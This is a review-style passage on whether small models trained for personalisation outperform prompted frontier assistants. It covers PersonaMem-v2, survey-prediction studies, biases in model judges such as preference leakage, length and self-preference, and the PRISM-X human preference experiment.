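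The trained model started as the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. After a short round of SFT came reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO, in which the model writes eight answers to each question and learns from how they compare. If r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for answer i, training makes that answer more or less likely according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

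On a multiple-choice question, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it picks the right option and 0 otherwise. If three of the model's eight answers are right, A is about 1.3 for those three and −0.8 for the other five. Multiple-choice questions made up 80% of the training. The other 20% were open questions, for which the three GPT-5-Chat judges supplied the reward.

With only multiple-choice practice, the model scored 13.1 points lower on open answers than with this mixture, which would put it below GPT-5-Chat. With only open practice, it scored 18.2 points lower on multiple choice and even 3.7 points lower on open answers, perhaps because the judges' rewards were less consistent.

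In the memory variant, the model reads up to 5,000 tokens at a time and rewrites its 2,000-token memory after each piece, without knowing what the user will ask. If C<sub>i</sub> is the next piece of history, M<sub>i</sub> the memory after reading it and q the final question, the same model f does both jobs:

$$M_i = f(C_i, M_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{y} = f(M_T, q)$$

The reward for the final answer ŷ counts towards every memory update that led to it, so the model learns to keep what is likely to be useful later. Answering from the memory takes a sixteenth of the input, although the model still has to read the whole history once to write the memory.

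The paper's text gives the main scores. Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, reproduce several others from the same benchmark:

| Model, with a 32,000-token history | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 30.5% | |
| Qwen3-4B after SFT | 35.0% | |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 56.0% |
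| The same training, with memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.7% | |

With 5,000 questions, the margin of error on a difference is about 2 points. The memory variant's advantage on multiple choice could therefore be due to chance, but the lead over GPT-5-Chat is too large to be due to chance. Training added 23.3 points on multiple choice, while moving to GPT-5-Chat would have added 15.1.

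The paper's abstract gives a range of 37–48% for the frontier models, the strongest general models of the time, but its results section gives 40–55%. The first range seems to come from the multiple-choice scores that Ke and colleagues list, where every OpenAI model except GPT-5-nano falls between 37.5% (GPT-4.1-mini with long histories) and 48.7% (GPT-5-mini with short ones). The second covers only the GPT-5 family and includes open answers. Its upper end must come from these answers, since no frontier model has a listed multiple-choice score above 48.7%. GPT-5-nano's 33.9% with long histories is below both ranges.

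The small model's lead on multiple choice is 8.2 points over GPT-5-Chat but only 5.1 over GPT-5-mini. On open answers, the best GPT-5 variant seems to have reached about 55%, almost level with the 56.0% of the trained model that read the full history. The abstract's claim that the small model outperforms GPT-5 also needs some care, because GPT-5-Chat answers without extended reasoning, while the small model could reason first. Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning models did best.

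### What the small model had practised

The small model also had an advantage because it trained on questions made by the same process as the test questions. The two sets covered different users, which rules out simple memorization, but the conversations had the same style, the preferences were of the same kinds, and GPT-5 wrote the right and wrong options in the same way.

Familiarity with the format can't be the whole explanation, because SFT on the same material added only 4.5 points. But reinforcement learning rewards anything that separates right options from wrong ones, including habits specific to the benchmark. The frontier models were 48.9% accurate when a preference matched a stereotype about the user and 33.0% accurate when it went against one. When they had to distinguish someone else's preferences from the user's, accuracy fell to 17.5%. The dataset includes such cases on purpose,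 so a model trained on it can learn not to rely on stereotypes and to check whose preference is being stated. Those habits are useful in general, but a line or two in GPT-5-Chat's prompt might have produced some of them.

Training on multiple-choice questions does little to improve open answers, so the gain may not carry over to a different test either.

Even a fair win here would be a win at inferring preferences, and a stated profile removes most of the need to infer them. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) took 1,000 preferences from PersonaMem-v2 and compared the original conversations with versions where the user stated the preference outright. They asked each model about the preference directly, then gave it a task where the preference should matter. To pass the task, a model's answer had to reflect the preference better than its own answer without any history.

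Given the original conversations, Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 56.1% of the preferences and acted on 37.6%. When the user had stated the preferences, it recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9%. Stating them nearly doubled how often the model acted on them, without any training. Training could still reduce the remaining failures, though the model had to find each preference in a long history, which is harder than having it in the system message.

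Newer frontier models also score higher at following stated wishes than at inferring unstated ones. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in eight configurations, on a different benchmark built from anonymised social-media activity. Overall scores ranged from 47.7 to 53.7 out of 100. The systems scored 72.6 to 77.5 for ranking posts when a user had told the feed to show more or less of something, but only 5.8 to 24.2 on the same measure when they had to infer a hidden motivation. The two tasks differ in other ways too, and the benchmark includes no small trained model.

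Models also still struggle to infer a user's profile from their history in *FinPerMA* (2026), a test of personalised financial questions. Access to the user's history raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 31.2% to 46.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 23.3% to 40.1%. So the low scores of frontier models on PersonaMem-v2 are probably not just due to the models' age, and training may still help a lot when no one has written a profile of the user.

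Other trained models have also outperformed prompted ones at inferring what users are like. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) compared a trained model with two prompted ones at writing user descriptions from activity logs. On one dataset, the trained model scored 0.893 for truthfulness, against 0.725 for GPT-5.1 and 0.769 for Claude 4.5, and its descriptions also predicted later behaviour better.

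If training helps mainly with inferring a user's preferences, a buyer can use both methods by having a small trained model write a user profile and giving it to a large general assistant in a prompt. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, trained an 8B model to condense a user's history into a written summary that any other model can read in its prompt. The 8B model averaged 75.1% across nine benchmarks, 4.2 points more than GPT-OSS-20B. The summaries helped several downstream models, by 0.76% to 8.70% depending on the model and the task.

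### PersonaEdit

A larger prompted model performed best in an experiment in *PERSONAEDIT* (Huang, Chen and Yen, 2026). The experiment used answers from 30 people who had taken part in 15 waves of an American opinion survey. Models had to predict each person's answers to further questions, usually more than 700 per person.

Their method edits a model's weights directly. It treats a survey answer like a fact: if someone said they worry a little about being the victim of a terrorist attack, the edit makes the model complete that question with "Worry a little". The researchers grouped each person's answers by how Llama 3.1 8B represents them internally and chose about 200 that covered the groups well. They then compared the edited Llama with the original and with two OpenAI models, using four prompts:

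| User information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Edited Llama | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.38% | 44.67% | 43.89% | 37.63% |
| Three relevant earlier answers | 43.00% | 45.73% | 47.64% | 48.39% |
| Demographic details | 41.44% | 45.35% | 47.01% | 49.67% |
| Both | 44.60% | 47.00% | 49.72% | 51.51% |

(Two of the paper's tables swap the middle figures for the edited model. The order here agrees with the gains that the paper reports.)

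The edited model did better in the first row, but it had about 200 of the person's answers in its weights, while GPT-5.4 had no information about that person. With the fullest prompt, GPT-5.4 led by 4.5 points, even though the prompt included only three earlier answers at a time and the edited model had the same prompt as well as its edits. All 200 or so survey answers are short enough to fit easily in GPT-5.4's prompt, and including them might have widened its lead.

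By the earlier formula, editing added 2.4 points to the prompted Llama, and moving to GPT-5.4 added 6.9. Editing added so little partly because prompting had already produced most of the improvement. The original Llama with the fullest prompt scored 44.60%, about the same as the edited Llama with no prompt. In PersonaMem-v2, by contrast, the small model started barely above chance.

GPT-5.4 mini also beat the edited model, and its result may matter more to a buyer because its runs cost $9.63 in total, compared with $57.58 for GPT-5.4. The edited model keeps its advantage where user data must stay on local hardware, or where a prompt can't carry information about the user. But the method needs a separate set of edits for every user, so it provides little evidence about training one model to follow many profiles. Choosing a survey answer is also much easier to score than writing a response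 that someone would like.

### Predicting survey respondents

Survey predictions have another weakness, which is that a model can score well while knowing nothing about the person. If most people worry a little about terrorism, predicting "a little" for everyone will usually be right. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, remove this advantage. Let z<sub>pi</sub> be person p's answer to question i on a scale from 0 to 100, ẑ<sub>pi</sub> the model's prediction, and z̄<sub>i</sub> the average human answer to the question. They subtract the average from both and measure how well what remains matches:

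$$R^2 = \text{Corr}^2\left(z_{pi} - \bar z_i,\; \hat z_{pi} - \bar z_i\right)$$

A model that gives everyone the same answer to a question gets no credit here for distinguishing people. On 133 survey questions with 1,728 participants, the results were low:

| Prompted model | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, empty persona | 0.10% |
| GPT-4.1, demographic details | 2.19% |
| GPT-4.1, full persona from earlier surveys | 4.44% |
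| GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro | 2.19–3.44% |

More information about the person helped GPT-4.1, but newer models did not do better. On an ordinary accuracy scale, GPT-4.1 with the full persona scored 75.8 out of 100, below the 76.9 scored by predicting the average of the other participants' answers.

The persona's small effect was real, though. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else, as in a swapped-profile test, the 4.44% fell to at most 0.036% across 10,000 attempts. The participants were also consistent enough to predict. In a related survey that repeated questions after about four weeks, 61.2% of the variation around the average answers was stable.

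Another research team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. This brought the spread of its predictions closer to that of human answers, but made the model worse at predicting which people would differ on which questions. The spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human level, while the question-specific individual variation captured by the predictions fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71. For a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on the related survey, the individual variation captured fell from 5.67 percentage points to 0.52.

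A general persona may not contain the answer to a specific question. For example, someone's age and personality scores are little help in predicting whether they like cilantro. But a simple statistical model using the same records and other people's answers to each question explained 9.0% of the individual differences, about twice as much as GPT-4.1. So the records contained some information that neither prompting nor fine-tuning extracted.

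### Controls for a fair comparison

The most important control is to take the training and test data from different sources. Ahn and colleagues show how much this can matter. They examined a Qwen model with 14 billion weights that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social-science studies, and compared it with GPT-4o mini, which had received no such training:

| Model | Studies used in training | Studies held out |
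|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Qwen, DPO | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 1.50% | 1.77% |

SFT appears to be a fivefold improvement over GPT-4o mini on familiar studies, but it does worse than GPT-4o mini on new ones. PersonaMem-v2 falls between these two cases because it tests on new users created by the same process as the training users.

*MemFold* (2026) uses a better design. It trains a memory system on PersonaMem, the predecessor of PersonaMem-v2, and also tests it on two benchmarks from other teams. Those benchmarks have 1,000 and 500 questions. PersonaMem's short-history test has only 50, so its margin of error is about 14 points.

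Repeating a training run doesn't replace this control. In *P-GenRM* (2026), 8B models trained for personalisation beat 70B models, and their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. But the intervals come from five runs of the same experiment, so they show that the result is repeatable but not that it would hold on data from other sources.

The large model's prompt should also prepare it for the task. Worked examples from the training set would show what counts as a personalised answer on the benchmark. Examples with full histories would be very long, so each could include only the relevant conversation, the question and the correct answer. It may be enough to explain that some preferences contradict stereotypes and that some belong to other people. A tester could refine the prompt on PersonaMem-v2's 2,000 validation questions without using the test set.

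Each model also needs access to the same information about the user. If a small model is trained on 200 of someone's answers, the large model should be able to read those 200 answers or retrieve from them without limit. If the real application would allow less, for example because of cost or privacy, the tester can also report a separate result under those limits. Testers can also run every model without user information, as *FinPerMA* does, to calculate the equivalent of a profile gain.

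Testers should run a current large model themselves. Ke and colleagues report 62.9% on PersonaMem-v2 for their own 4B system and describe it as better than strong proprietary models. But they copied those models' scores from the 2025 paper, although GPT-5.5 was already available. The copied scores are for multiple choice, while they describe their own system as writing free-form answers. They also list the earlier GRPO model at 35.6% instead of 53.8%, apparently because they copied the score of the version trained only on open questions. Any of these differences could change the apparent lead by several points.

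## How model judges can favour one side

Many of the results that favour training rely on a judge model. Using more questions averages out the judge's random errors but not its bias, which can easily be as large as the measured lead. The risk is high in this field because the same model often has several roles. It may write the training answers, write the test, grade the results, and even be one of the models compared.

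### Preference leakage

A model trained on another model's answers picks up their style and formatting as well as their content. If the teacher model later judges the student's answers, it may favour them because they resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this bias in *Preference Leakage*. When a steerability-trained model is compared with a general assistant that is only prompted, the bias usually favours the trained model.

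A judge can also favour one side if it is related to the teacher. One may have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or both may belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

To measure the bias, Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 requests. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B separately on each teacher's answers. They started from the pretrained versions of both models, so no earlier assistant training could bring in another teacher's style. The teachers then judged the resulting student models against each other on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0.

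Let WR(i, j) be the win rate of teacher i's student when model j is the judge. The preference leakage score for two teachers is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{WR(i,i) - A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j) - A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right], \qquad A(i,j) = \frac{WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)}{2}$$

A(i, j) is the student's average win rate under the two judges, so each fraction shows how far above that average a teacher rates its own student.

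On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student had a win rate against Gemini's student of 55.1% with GPT-4o as judge and 36.8% with Gemini as judge. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of these two differences, 18.4%.

When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the change in win rate, in points, from switching judges. Here the win rate is 55.1% with one judge and 36.8% with the other, a difference of 18.3 points, which is enough to reverse the winner. If the judges are equally biased in opposite directions, a neutral judge would give a win rate halfway between theirs, so each is off by about half the score.

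These are the averages over both benchmarks, including a later experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

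The score only detects differences between two judges, so the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama do not prove that these judges are fair. If both favour the same style, they will agree about the two students but could still favour either student over a third model with a different style. Replacing a GPT judge with a Llama judge may therefore leave some of the bias.

The bias shrank when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged instead of the teachers, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Weaker judges may also choose more randomly, which would lower the score. The bias hardly weakened when a student wrote the training answers for a new student; the score was still 19–22%.

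The size of the bias depended heavily on the training method. SFT on the teacher's answers produced the 23.6%. DPO, where the teacher only chose between two answers, produced 5.2%, and putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt produced −2.7%. So a prompted model gets little benefit from this bias even when its examples come from the judge. Janus was trained with the method most prone to the bias, SFT on answers that the judge wrote. Its DPO stage probably added little bias, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both answers in each pair, so its style could not distinguish them.

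Smaller students tended to show more leakage, perhaps because they mostly learn features that recur in every answer, such as formatting. This matters for profile-trained models, which are usually small. But the trend is weak. The leakage score was 26.8% for a Llama 3 student with 1 billion weights and 23.4% for one with 8 billion, and among the Qwen 2.5 students it was highest for the one with 3 billion.

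Leakage was also greater on subjective questions, such as writing tasks, than on mathematics, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly states the reverse. Whether an explanation suits a beginner is highly subjective, so this bias could have a large effect on tests of profile-following.

The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, and were right only 30% to 53% of the time on yes/no or two-way choices. But a small classifier identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. The answers clearly carry the teacher's style, which can affect a verdict even when the judge doesn't recognise the source. Telling a judge to be impartial is therefore unlikely to help much.

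Li and colleagues tested that correction and several others. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers that people had already labelled. One answer in each pair came from a model related to GPT-4. They measured error bias, which is how often GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people had preferred the other one, minus how often it chose the other answer when people had preferred the related model's.

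| Correction | Error bias (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warn the judge about the bias | 18.3 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase before judging | 18.7 |
| Subtract one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Subtract an estimate from similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last correction helped much, and it needs a separate set of cases from which to estimate the bias.

In another experiment, a model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style before a judge saw them. This cut the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. But profiles often specify tone and format, so this correction would remove much of what a steerability test is meant to measure.

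Profile gain offers better protection. A trained model's inherited style is the same with and without the profile, so most of the leakage cancels.

### Length

A longer answer gives a judge more places to find whatever the rubric mentions, so judges often favour it. The bias helps whichever side writes more, which was Janus in its contest with GPT-4-0613 but the persona-trained model's opponent in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*

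On PersonaFeedback's easy questions about a specific user's circumstances, a judge that knew nothing about the users could have looked quite good at personalisation by picking the wordier answer. Tao and colleagues used a scoring model to rate how wordy each answer was. The wordier answer was correct 84% of the time on these questions, while GPT-4.1, which had the user's full profile, scored 90.6%. On the hard questions, the wordier answer was correct only 61% of the time. Part of the link between wordiness and correctness is legitimate, because tailoring an answer usually takes extra words.

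One way to control for length is to fit a model of the judge's choices. If d is the trained model's answer length minus its opponent's, the tester estimates a and b in

$$P(\text{trained model wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\,d)}}$$

Setting d to zero gives the expected win rate for answers of equal length. However, length is sometimes part of the profile. The professional programmer wants two bare lines of code, and a correction for length would take away credit that a model earned by writing only those lines. The tester should therefore publish the win rate with and without the correction, and report results separately for profiles that mention length.

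### Self-preference and answer order

Self-preference is a judge's bias towards its own answers. It helps the prompted side when a prompted frontier assistant also judges the answers, as GPT-5-Chat did for the open answers in PersonaMem-v2.

A judge may rank its own answers first because it is biased or because they are the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two explanations by taking the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracting a gold judgement, which stands in for the answer's true quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, instead compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

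Model judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers from all four, with no judge rating its own output. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available support, compared with 54.4% from the other three judges. The Yi judge gave Yi answers only 49.7%, but the other three gave them 42.1%. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 points, and the Qwen judge's figure was higher because Qwen's answers got more support from the other judges too. The average bias across the four families was 6.7 points, and it remained after controlling for length and human judgements of quality.

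Familiarity seems to explain much of this. On average, the judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Adding that difference to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect. Familiarity would also explain preference leakage, since a student's answers resemble its teacher's. When one model is teacher, judge and opponent, preference leakage favours the student while the family effect favours the opponent.

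The order of the answers was a bigger problem. Awuni and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of cases, rising to 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Indecision alone can't explain these rates. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, its verdict changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A higher rate means the judge is partly choosing by position.

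Showing the judge the two answers in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie cancels the effect of order, but also discards any real preference the judge had in those cases. These judges were fairly old open models. Current ones may well be steadier, which a tester can easily check.

### Answers that repeat the profile

A judge that is given a user's profile may reward an answer for mentioning the profile, whether or not the mention helps the user. In a test by Spohn and colleagues, answers that feigned familiarity with the user gained about half a point when the judge had attribute descriptions. When the judge had no profile, feigned familiarity raised the personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, while the overall quality score fell from 8.06 to 6.46.

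Giving the judge a persona helped but didn't solve the problem, as the score still rose from 0.81 to 1.78. (The paper does not explain how an average on a scale from 1 to 10 can be below 1.)

Models also include irrelevant profile details in their answers. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) attributes this to a tendency to reuse whatever is in the context. In its example, the stored profile describes someone who enjoys a lively home full of guests, and the request is about buying something for a moody cat. A model may bring up the love of company even though it has nothing to do with the cat.

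People can find references to their profile irritating. In one PersonaFeedback example, a user asked for an adventure film with creative action scenes. Annotators rejected an answer that predicted the user would write three pages of notes on upgrading their bike, and suggested recording the path of a motorcycle stunt beside the game sketches in their physics notebook. A judge that counts references to the profile would probably have given that answer a high score.

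It is unclear which side gains when a judge rewards answers for repeating profile details. Training on profiles may teach a model to display them, but a prompted assistant can just as easily repeat words from its system message. The swapped-profile test doesn't catch the problem, because an answer stuffed with details from profile A will score well against A and badly against B. A better safeguard is to have the judge check for the fault directly. In the study with the cat, GPT-4.1 scored each type of error on a checklist and agreed closely with two human annotators (weighted kappa 0.87).

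### Predicting what one person prefers

Even an unbiased judge may fail to predict what a particular user would choose. *PERSONAJUDGE* compared judge models with 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either of two answers or stay neutral. Without information about the annotator, the judges matched that person's choice 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, compared with 33% for random guessing. The figures rose to 58% and 56% in the recommended set-up, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of the person's earlier choices and their spoken reasons for them.

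Averaged over all the set-ups, however, personalised judging did no better than always guessing the person's most frequent answer. But the personal examples did carry some information. When someone disagreed with the majority, the personalised judges predicted that person's exact choice about 36% of the time, whereas guessing the majority's choice would always be wrong.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that writes research reports tailored to a scientist's papers. Before writing, the tool proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics. Given a simulated scientist's profile, judge models chose the personalised actions over generic ones 91–95% of the time. Yet five real users in an early trial liked both kinds about equally, accepting around 60% of each. The judges could evidently recognise personalisation, but that doesn't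 mean they could tell whether someone wanted it.

The researchers then asked four judge models to predict which outputs 21 other users had liked. The test had two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better than that. Of 31 personalisation papers at a major 2025 conference, 17 used judge models, and only ten of those checked the judges' reliability. Only two of the 31 included a study with real users.

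Model judges may do better at spotting bad mismatches. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of 47 listeners, the judges identified 66% of the episodes that clashed strongly with a listener's tastes. This helps screen out failures but is less useful for choosing between two reasonable answers.

### General and personalised scoring models

Some testers use a reward model as the judge, and developers use the same kind of model to select training data. Most reward models learn from general preferences. PersonaFeedback tested whether that is enough for them to recognise which answer suits a particular user. It used 8,298 pairs of answers for which nine annotators had picked the better one for a given user profile. The annotators played the role of the user, so the benchmark reflects what people think someone else would want.

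The best general reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 79.0% overall, close to the 80.0% scored by GPT-4.1, the best chat model. On easy questions about the user's own circumstances it was further behind, scoring 85.2% against 90.6%, but it was slightly ahead on the hard ones. Other reward models scored much lower, down to 64.8%.

Tao and colleagues also trained small reward models with and without personalised data. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 3B:

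| Training | Specific, easy | Specific, medium | Specific, hard | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (used as a chat model) | 70.1% | 64.2% | 57.6% | 64.9% |
| General preferences | 59.6% | 64.3% | 62.7% | 65.8% |
| General and personalised preferences | 88.7% | 71.2% | 64.8% | 74.0% |

Almost all of the gain with the personalised data was on easy questions, where one answer is usually generic. The training pairs had the same contrast, because GPT-4o mini wrote the preferred answer with a profile and the rejected answer without one. A model could do well on both the training pairs and the easy questions by learning to spot a tailored answer, or even just a longer one. On hard questions, where both answers are tailored, the gain was only 2.1 points. The personalised version also had 10,000 training pairs on top of the 3,632 general ones, so some of its gain may come from having more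 data.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also finds that general training is not enough for reward models to capture individual preferences, and that larger models are not reliably better at it. So a tester can't assume that a high-ranking general reward model will be good at judging how well a response fits a particular user.

### Who wrote the data and who judged

The table shows how these biases apply to the main comparisons between training and prompting. The last column covers only judge bias, not other advantages such as practice on similar questions.

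| Comparison | Source of training data | Source of test | Judge | Expected direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus against small open assistants | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Towards Janus |
| Janus against GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Unknown: leakage helps Janus, self-preference helps its opponent |
| Janus, human comparison | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Students who saw GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers | Probably towards Janus |
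| *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, persona DPO against ordinary DPO | Existing preference data, with personas by Llama 3.1 405B | Existing requests, with personas by Llama 3.1 405B | Prometheus | Small, as both models learned from the same answers |
| *WikiPersonas*, trained model against Zephyr | GPT-4 wrote the profiles and chose the answers | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Probably slightly towards the trained model |
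| *Steerable by Design*, fine-tuned Pythia against prompted models | GPT-4.1 mini | New concepts in the training template | GPT-5.6 Luna | Probably slightly towards Pythia |
| *PersonaMem-v2*, open answers | GPT-5, with rewards from GPT-5-Chat | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Chat | Unknown: the rewards help the small model, self-preference helps GPT-5-Chat |
| *PersonaMem-v2*, multiple choice | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | None (answer key) | None |
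| *PERSONAEDIT* | Survey participants | Survey participants | None (real answers) | None |

In PersonaMem-v2, training rewarded the small model for whatever the judges liked, which gives it a more direct advantage on open answers than ordinary leakage would. Nobody has measured whether this advantage outweighs the judges' preference for their own outputs. The small model's lead on multiple choice doesn't have this problem.

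Even the rows that point towards the trained model involve some guesswork, because developers rarely disclose all their training data. A prompted assistant may also have learned from GPT answers, in which case it would benefit from leakage too, and the bias towards the trained model would be smaller. *WikiPersonas* is the easiest to defend because its main evidence compares each model with itself.

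### A procedure for checking a judge

1. List every model that wrote training answers, profiles, test questions or reference answers. Choose at least two judges from developers with no model on that list and none in the contest. Publish each judge's result separately. If they disagree by more than the size of the lead, the lead is not secure.

2. Show every pair of answers in both orders, and count a changed verdict as a tie. Publish how often verdicts change, and replace any judge that changes more than half of them.

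3. Give the win rate with and without a correction for length, and report profiles that ask for short or long answers separately.

4. Run the swapped-profile test with each judge. Then add a checklist item for irrelevant or forced references to the profile, since swapping will not catch those.

5. Have people judge a random sample of the same pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer, ideally using their own profiles. Calculate the error bias as well as the overall agreement, because a judge can agree with people most of the time and still make most of its mistakes in one direction.

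For example, suppose people judge 200 pairs and prefer the trained model in 100 and the prompted model in the other 100. A model judge wrongly gives the trained model 30 of the prompted model's wins, and gives the prompted model 15 of the trained model's. It agrees with people on 77.5% of the pairs, but its error bias is 15 points (30% minus 15%), and it gives the trained model a win rate of 57.5% instead of 50%. The margin of error on that bias is about 11 points, so detecting a much smaller bias would take a larger sample.

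## What people prefer in blind tests

Asking people avoids the biases of judge models, but the human tests of Janus and persona tailoring were small and relied largely on imaginary users. In a better test, people judge answers by their own preferences, without knowing which model wrote each one.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of this kind. The test compares training with prompting, although neither trained model learned to follow written profiles.

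### The PRISM-X experiment

The experiment builds on PRISM, a dataset from 2023. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves and how they wanted an AI to behave, talked with 21 language models, and rated the answers, about 46 each. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as Meta released it.
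- The pooled model was the same Llama after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings together.
- The personal model had DPO on the same ratings, plus a learned code for each participant.
- The prompted model was a Llama without this training that received information about the participant in its system message.

A personal code is a block of numbers that takes the place of ten tokens at the start of the input but doesn't correspond to any words. With so few ratings per person, learning each code from scratch would be difficult. Kirk and colleagues therefore built every code from the same ten shared blocks, V<sub>1</sub> to V<sub>10</sub>, and training only had to find how much of each block a person u needs:

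$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{u,k} V_k$$

Each training example contains a request x, the answer y⁺ that the person preferred and the answer y⁻ that they liked less. With a code c in front of the request, the first step is to calculate how much more the model π favours the preferred answer than its frozen starting copy π₀ does:

$$m(c) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, c)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x, c)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

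Here β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Training then adjusts the model, the blocks and the personal weights together to increase

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m(e_u)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m(e_0))$$

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first half uses the person's own code. The second uses a generic code, e₀, so that the model also works for people it knows nothing about. The pooled model has no codes and uses ordinary DPO, with the same base, ratings and settings. This makes it close to a matched control for the personal codes.

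Participants completed four rounds, each on a different topic: anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. The PRISM training data did not cover the last topic. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw one answer from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

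| Model | First choice after one answer | Ranked above generic model | Rating against generic (0–100 scale) | Weekly price against generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 59% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 58% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 43% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

(The second column gives probabilities from a statistical model of the full rankings.)

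If the models were equally good, each would be the first choice 25% of the time. The models ranked in the same order on all four measures, and the trained models' advantage was about as large for emotional wellbeing as for the other topics. The prompted model did worse than the generic one, even though the generic one had no information about the participant. The prompted model's information about the participant took up 175 or 581 tokens, depending on the version, compared with ten for a personal code.

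### Why the prompted model came last

Length explains much of the difference. First answers averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic one and 355 for the two trained ones, and people tended to choose longer answers. Kirk and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis controlling for length. In the table, odds of 1 mean people picked a model as often as the generic one.

| Model | Odds of first choice, before → after length control | Odds of top rank | Rating difference |
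|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.70 → 1.19 | +5.8 → +3.3 |
| Pooled | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.60 → 1.19 | +4.3 → +2.5 |
| Prompted | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 1.00 | −3.6 → −2.0 |

After controlling for answer length, the prompted model was no longer at a disadvantage in first choices or rankings, but its ratings were still a significant 2 points lower. The correction is most reliable for first choices, because later in a conversation people may write more to a model they already like and so get longer answers from it.

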